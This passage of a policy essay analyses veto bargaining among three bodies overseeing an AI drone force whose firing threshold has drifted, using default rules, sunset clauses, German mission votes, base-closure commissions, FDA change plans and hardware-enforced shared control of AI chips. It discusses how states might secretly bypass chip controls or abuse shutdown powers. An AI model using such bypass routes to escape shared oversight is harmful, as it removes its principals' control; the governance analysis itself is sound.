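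Both models leave out a reluctant principal's main advantage, which is that it can keep the existing policy by refusing to agree. In the first, the veto players always settle on a policy midway between their ideal policies. In the second, everyone gets nothing for any period in which they fail to agree. Tommasi and colleagues leave to future work the case in which last period's policy continues, which is the usual case for an AI-operated force. When the service refuses a correction on the coast, it keeps a threshold of 75, which it prefers to anything the other two would accept.

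## Rules that decide what happens when principals disagree

The service can keep the threshold at 75 by refusing to sign only because the threshold stays at 75 when the three bodies fail to agree. A rule could set a different default. Tsebelis's winset is, strictly, the set of outcomes that can defeat the default, but he writes about the status quo because the two are usually the same. In a study he cites of 541 bills in 18 Western European countries, parliaments' final vote was between the bill and the status quo in 73 percent of cases. In the other cases, a rule or a separate vote specified the default.

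Suppose the drones' authority to fire without human approval now expires every year. Unless all three bodies renew it, the threshold goes to 100 and a person must approve every shot. The winset then contains every threshold that all three bodies prefer to 100.

A lapse would put the setting at 100, which is 30 points from the service's ideal, so the service would accept anything above 40 to avoid it. The executive would accept anything above 60. The legislature's ideal is only 5 points from 100, so it would accept only settings above 90. All three therefore prefer anything between 90 and 100 to the lapse. If the executive makes the proposal, it will choose a setting just above 90, the closest it can get to its ideal of 80.

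Each body still has its veto, but bargaining power has shifted from the service to the legislature, which would lose the least from a lapse. The table shows how the result depends on the default.

| Threshold if nobody agrees | Settings all three prefer to it | Result if the executive proposes | Result if the legislature proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | none | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | none | 90 | 90 |
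| 97 | 93 to 97 | just above 93 | 95 |
| 100 | 90 to 100 | just above 90 | 95 |

If the default is 90, the threshold the three bodies originally authorised, the threshold returns to 90 and stays there, because 90 is in the core. The last two rows are less intuitive, because the executive gets a worse deal with a default of 97 than with a default of 100, even though all three bodies prefer 97 to 100.

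### Why a harsher fallback can help the proposer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explained this effect with a model of local spending referendums. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, spending defaults to an amount set by law, which the official cannot change. The official wants as much money as possible, so she proposes the largest budget that half the voters will accept.

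Suppose the median voter wants to spend $10 million, and every voter minds a dollar too much exactly as much as a dollar too little. If m is the median voter's ideal and q is a fallback below it, the largest budget that can pass is

E = 2m − q

If the fallback is $8 million, the official gets $12 million. If it is zero, she gets $20 million, twice what the median voter wants, because the alternative is to close the schools. Romer and Rosenthal prove, without assuming such symmetry, that lowering the fallback never reduces the budget voters approve, as long as the fallback is below the median voter's ideal. Voters can therefore be better off if the official is allowed to raise some tax without asking them.

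Oregon's school budgets provided a test. The amount a district could raise without a vote depended on its tax base in 1916, so many districts had a fallback of little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. *The twilight of the setter?* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2017) compared the two regimes and found that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. School budgets are very different from military force, but this is unusually direct evidence that changing the default can shift bargaining power.

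A 1976 bill in Congress proposed that federal programmes be reauthorised at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that such "sunset" rules might strengthen the agencies they were meant to discipline, because a busy committee unwilling to let an important programme end may approve whatever the agency requests.

The same could happen on the coast. Suppose expiry grounds the drones, and the legislature considers an unguarded coast as bad as a threshold 20 points from its ideal. It will accept any threshold above 75. If the service writes the renewal request, and the executive also dreads an unguarded coast, the service can get a threshold just above 75, which leaves the legislature almost exactly where the fault had left it. A mild fallback that the legislature can accept does much more to correct the drones than a drastic one.

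These calculations assume that the proposer knows what the others will accept. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) studies a proposer that lacks this knowledge but can make several offers. In this setting, a veto player has a reason to reject proposals it prefers to the status quo, in the hope of a better one. The legislature might refuse 91 because it expects an offer of 94 next week. If the authority expires in the meantime, the drones go to 100 even though everyone wanted a deal. A proposer may also know more than the others about what it is offering. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) examines this problem in bargaining where the responder may be unable to evaluate some policies. The legislature would be in this position if it had to take the service's word for how a new model behaves.

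### German missions that expire

Authority for German military missions abroad normally ends unless parliament renews it. In 1994, Germany's constitutional court ruled that the government needs parliament's approval to send armed forces abroad. The deployment law sets no time limit, but Wagner (2017) explains in *The Bundestag as a Champion of Parliamentary Control of Military Missions* that the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, normally approves missions for only 12 to 14 months. It must also vote again on any major change to a mission's size or mandate. The American force authorisation of 2001, by contrast, has no end date.

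By early 2017 the Bundestag had voted on deployments more than 140 times, including at least 18 times on the international force in Afghanistan and once on sending five soldiers to a headquarters in Liberia. It had never rejected a government request. On average, about 13 percent of the votes cast were against the request.

There are two possible explanations for why the Bundestag's record shows no refusals. One is that a German government normally controls a majority in parliament, so the Bundestag's veto adds little constraint of its own. Wagner also describes how the veto could matter without being used. Governments usually want broad support for military missions, so they consult members beforehand and request only what most of them will accept.

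A government can also make refusal less attractive by worsening the fallback, in Romer and Rosenthal's terms. In 2001, Chancellor Schröder lacked a secure majority within his coalition for a deployment, so he tied it to a vote of confidence. Coalition members who disliked the mission had to choose between accepting it and bringing down their own government.

Regular votes did not ensure that anyone checked whether a mission was working. *Missions in a Changing World* (2018), published by the Berlin research institute SWP, concluded that the long operations in Kosovo and Afghanistan showed the need for clearer benchmarks and systematic checks over time. An annual vote on the drones could also become routine unless the service had to report how many boats that scored 90 turned out to be hostile.

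### Base closures that took effect unless Congress stopped them

Most members of Congress may agree that the United States has too many military bases, but each will fight to save those in their own state or district. After Congress passed new restrictions on closures in 1977, the Pentagon closed no major base for about a decade.

Congress overcame its own resistance to closing military bases by changing what would happen if it did nothing. In the rounds of 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005, the Pentagon proposed a list of closures, and an independent commission reviewed and amended it. The president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the entire list within 45 days. A 1988 round used a similar procedure.

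The closure lists took effect in all five rounds and together closed roughly 350 installations. In 2005, the House voted 324 to 85 against a resolution to block the list. A member could vote to save a local base without endangering the closures, because most colleagues had no reason to do the same.

The procedure did not guarantee good decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the one-time cost of the 2005 round grew from $21 billion to about $35 billion. The procedure also depended on trust. In 1995, President Clinton accepted the list but tried to preserve jobs at two large bases by handing their work to private contractors. Many in Congress thought he was acting for political advantage, and the next round came ten years later. The Pentagon asked repeatedly for another round in the 2010s, but a default that favours change has to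 be created by somebody with the power to do so, and Congress refused.

On the coast, a commission could recommend a threshold that takes effect unless all three bodies agree on another. If it chose 90, the service and the executive would object but could not persuade the legislature to replace it. The commission could also choose 72 or 94, which are in the core too. This rule ends the deadlock by letting the commission move the threshold anywhere within the core, as drift could before.

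### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

A hospital's AI can need retraining too, for example when the hospital buys a new scanner. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordinarily has to approve a significant change to such a device before its maker can sell the new version. Since December 2022, a statute has let the FDA approve certain changes before anyone makes them.

The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will implement and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can later retrain the model on new scans without another application, as long as the new version passes the agreed tests. A change outside the plan goes through the ordinary process.

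By 2025, the FDA had authorised dozens of AI devices with such plans, still a small share of the total. This record is too short to show how often updates under a plan cause harm. The main weakness of a plan is that it covers only foreseen changes. It also relies on the maker to judge whether a change falls within the plan, and makers have an interest in deciding that it does.

Unlike the other two rules, this one does not change the default. Its advantage is that the regulator consents before a particular fault has created winners and losers.

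### Which rule would suit the drones

The table compares five rules the three bodies could adopt for the coastal force, assuming they authorised a threshold of 90 that has drifted to 75.

| Rule | Resulting threshold | Who could abuse it | What the principals give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority expires and the threshold goes to 100 | 90 to 100 | The legislature, by stalling | Assurance that the drones can act quickly |
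| The force returns to the last approved version | 90, if an update caused the drift | Anyone who dislikes a later improvement | Improvements that all three have not approved |
| Engineers make corrections approved in advance | 90, if the plan foresaw the fault | Whoever collects the test data | A fresh decision on each correction |
| Any two of the three decide | 80 | Any two, against the third | The security of the original bargain |
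| One technical authority decides | Anywhere from 70 to 95 | The authority, or whoever captures it | Direct control over the threshold |

Returning to the last approved version is quick and needs no new agreement about where the threshold should be. But if the threshold drifted because raids became rarer, the old software has the same fault, so the rule should specify how often the drones must be right as well as which model they must run. The rule also needs to limit who may invoke it. If any principal can force a return by declaring a dispute, the service could undo an improvement that made the drones more cautious.

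Corrections approved in advance could help when the old version is no better than the current one. Suppose the three bodies agree that engineers will recalibrate the setting whenever fewer than 85 of the last 100 boats that scored 90 were hostile. If the true rate is still 90 percent, this test will raise a false alarm about 4 percent of the time. If the rate has fallen to 75 percent, it will detect the problem about 99 percent of the time. When raids are rare, however, it may take months to collect 100 such boats. The service would also be recording the outcomes, and it prefers a setting of 75, so an outside body should check the records.

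The three bodies would also have to agree on what counts as a hostile boat. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that collective decisions could shape AI development at many points, including data labelling and the choice of training objectives, but they do not propose a specific mechanism. Joint rules for labelling the drones' past encounters would at least give the principals less to dispute when someone reports a fault.

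An advance plan can include several possible corrections. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) shows that a proposer who is unsure what a veto player wants can sometimes do best by offering it a set of options to choose from, especially when a veto is likely. The service could offer the legislature several tested settings instead of guessing which one it would accept. The plan could also set numerical thresholds above which a change needs the full review under Directive 3000.09.

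Majority voting, which requires two approvals out of three, handles most ordinary errors better than unanimity does. But in this example it corrects the threshold to 80, not 90. The executive's preferred threshold lies between those of the other two principals, so one of them will always support it against any move away from that threshold. The same majority could have cut the authorised threshold from 90 to 80 on the day the drones entered service, even with no fault to correct. If the legislature had expected this, it might have refused to field the drones.

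A larger alliance could require a qualified majority instead. Suppose five governments want thresholds of 70, 75, 80, 90 and 95. Under unanimity, no setting from 70 to 95 can be changed. If any four governments can decide, only settings from 75 to 90 are locked in, so the alliance could correct a drift to 72 over the objection of the government that wants 70. Under a simple majority, only 80 is locked in. Requiring fewer votes makes drift easier to correct, but it also gives the governments at the extremes more reason to leave the alliance.

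A technical authority could act fastest, since engineers would need only one approval. The main objection is the freedom it would have. The three bodies could limit that freedom by giving the authority one task, such as keeping the effective threshold at 90, and dissolving it after a few years, as Congress did with the base-closure commissions. An authority that depends on the supplier for its information could still end up defending the supplier's model.

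The expected results suggest a combined rule. The default would be an effective threshold of 90, which engineers would restore under a plan made in advance. If they could not do so within, say, two months, the threshold would rise to 100. No armed force appears to have tried this, so the case for it rests on the model and on analogies with other fields. The three bodies would also have to adopt the rule before the drones came into use, because after a drift to 75 the service would have a strong reason to veto it.

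The principals could also let any one of them halt the force. A halt stops the harmful behaviour at once, but it does not settle what the force should do instead. The force then stays halted by default, and anyone who wants the drones operating again must bargain with the principal that stopped them.

### When authority lapses in combat

Expiry is most dangerous when raiders are attacking. Suppose twelve boats approach together just after the threshold has gone to 100, and two operators, working separately, each need half a minute to judge a boat. They make the last decision three minutes later, when a boat travelling at 40 knots has covered nearly 4 kilometres. If the lapse grounded the drones instead, nobody would be guarding the coast. Raiders who knew the expiry date could time their attack for it.

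The legislature could also exploit the danger of a lapse by delaying renewal until the raiding season, when the service and the executive would be desperate for a deal. But a lapse during war would also be worse for the legislature, so it would concede more to whoever wrote the renewal request. Expiry could therefore be least effective at correcting a fault during war, when the fault is most dangerous.

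Under German law, a military mission remains approved for a short period after its deadline while the Bundestag decides whether to extend it, provided the government requested the extension in time. In an emergency, the government may act first and ask for approval afterwards, but it must end the mission if parliament refuses.

If the service and the executive could extend the drones' present behaviour without the legislature, they would keep extending 75, because both prefer it to anything the legislature would accept. An extension at the authorised 90 would remove most of their incentive to keep renewing it, while still letting the drones fire without requesting approval. This would work only if engineers could restore 90 quickly. The three bodies would also have to limit how often an extension could be used, since an executive might otherwise declare an emergency every year.

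### Building shared control into the machines

A government with physical control of a force might ignore a rule that exists only on paper, so some researchers have proposed hardware that enforces joint decisions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor that would let an AI chip run only work that follows an agreed set of rules. The proposal is mainly for the powerful chips in data centres, and the technology does not yet exist in the form described.

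In the basic design, a small group of major states or blocs must all sign any new rules. Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chips lock down if nobody has installed a replacement. A majority of the group can extend the current rules when the members cannot agree on new ones. Without this provision, a single state could threaten to let everyone's chips lock down unless it got its way. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could do more harm, because refusing to sign would disable only its rivals' chips.

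If an extension needs many signatures, a few states can again block it to make demands. With three members and a majority rule, two could refuse together and make demands of the third. If it needs few signatures, a state might approve stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove remotely which rules they are running, but a state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. They also suggest signing devices that cannot approve two conflicting updates, though these would need further research.

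Instead of unanimity, the states could require a set number of votes. If seven votes out of ten were enough to pass a change, a state would need four to block it alone. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand enough votes to do this, because the others might otherwise write rules that slowed down a particular state's chips. The negotiations over the voting system could therefore bring vetoes back.

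A baseline set of rules could make the loss of a veto easier to accept. When the current rules expired, the chips would fall back to the baseline, which would permit small-scale computing and perhaps most ordinary uses of AI, but not research on the most advanced systems. A state that disliked the latest rules could refuse them without losing all use of its chips. The threshold of 100 would work similarly on the coast, since the drones could still patrol, and could fire with a human's approval. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for the first versions of their hardware. A drone that can ask a human looks much easier to build, although an enemy could capture it and have plenty of time to tamper with it.

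Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, consider a simpler kind of shared control, where a system runs only if several people enter their passwords. The parties could also physically divide the system's components among themselves, in case someone broke the passwords. Critch and Krueger suggest that shutting down some systems might require everyone's agreement, while any party could shut down others alone. They warn that if society depended on a system, a malicious actor could abuse the power to threaten a shutdown, so the other parties should probably be able to revoke that power.

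Critch and Krueger also worry that the parties might shut a shared system down so often that it would no longer be worth sharing. They think this could happen if there were widespread doubt or disagreement about whether the system was working correctly. Such doubt or disagreement is likely when a model's faults show up only in disputed statistics. Suppose ten allies share a drone force, each can halt it for a day, and each does so by mistake on 1 percent of days. If their mistakes are independent, the force will be idle on nearly 10 percent of days, or about 35 days a year. An ally whose coast was raided on one of those days might decide to build its own force.
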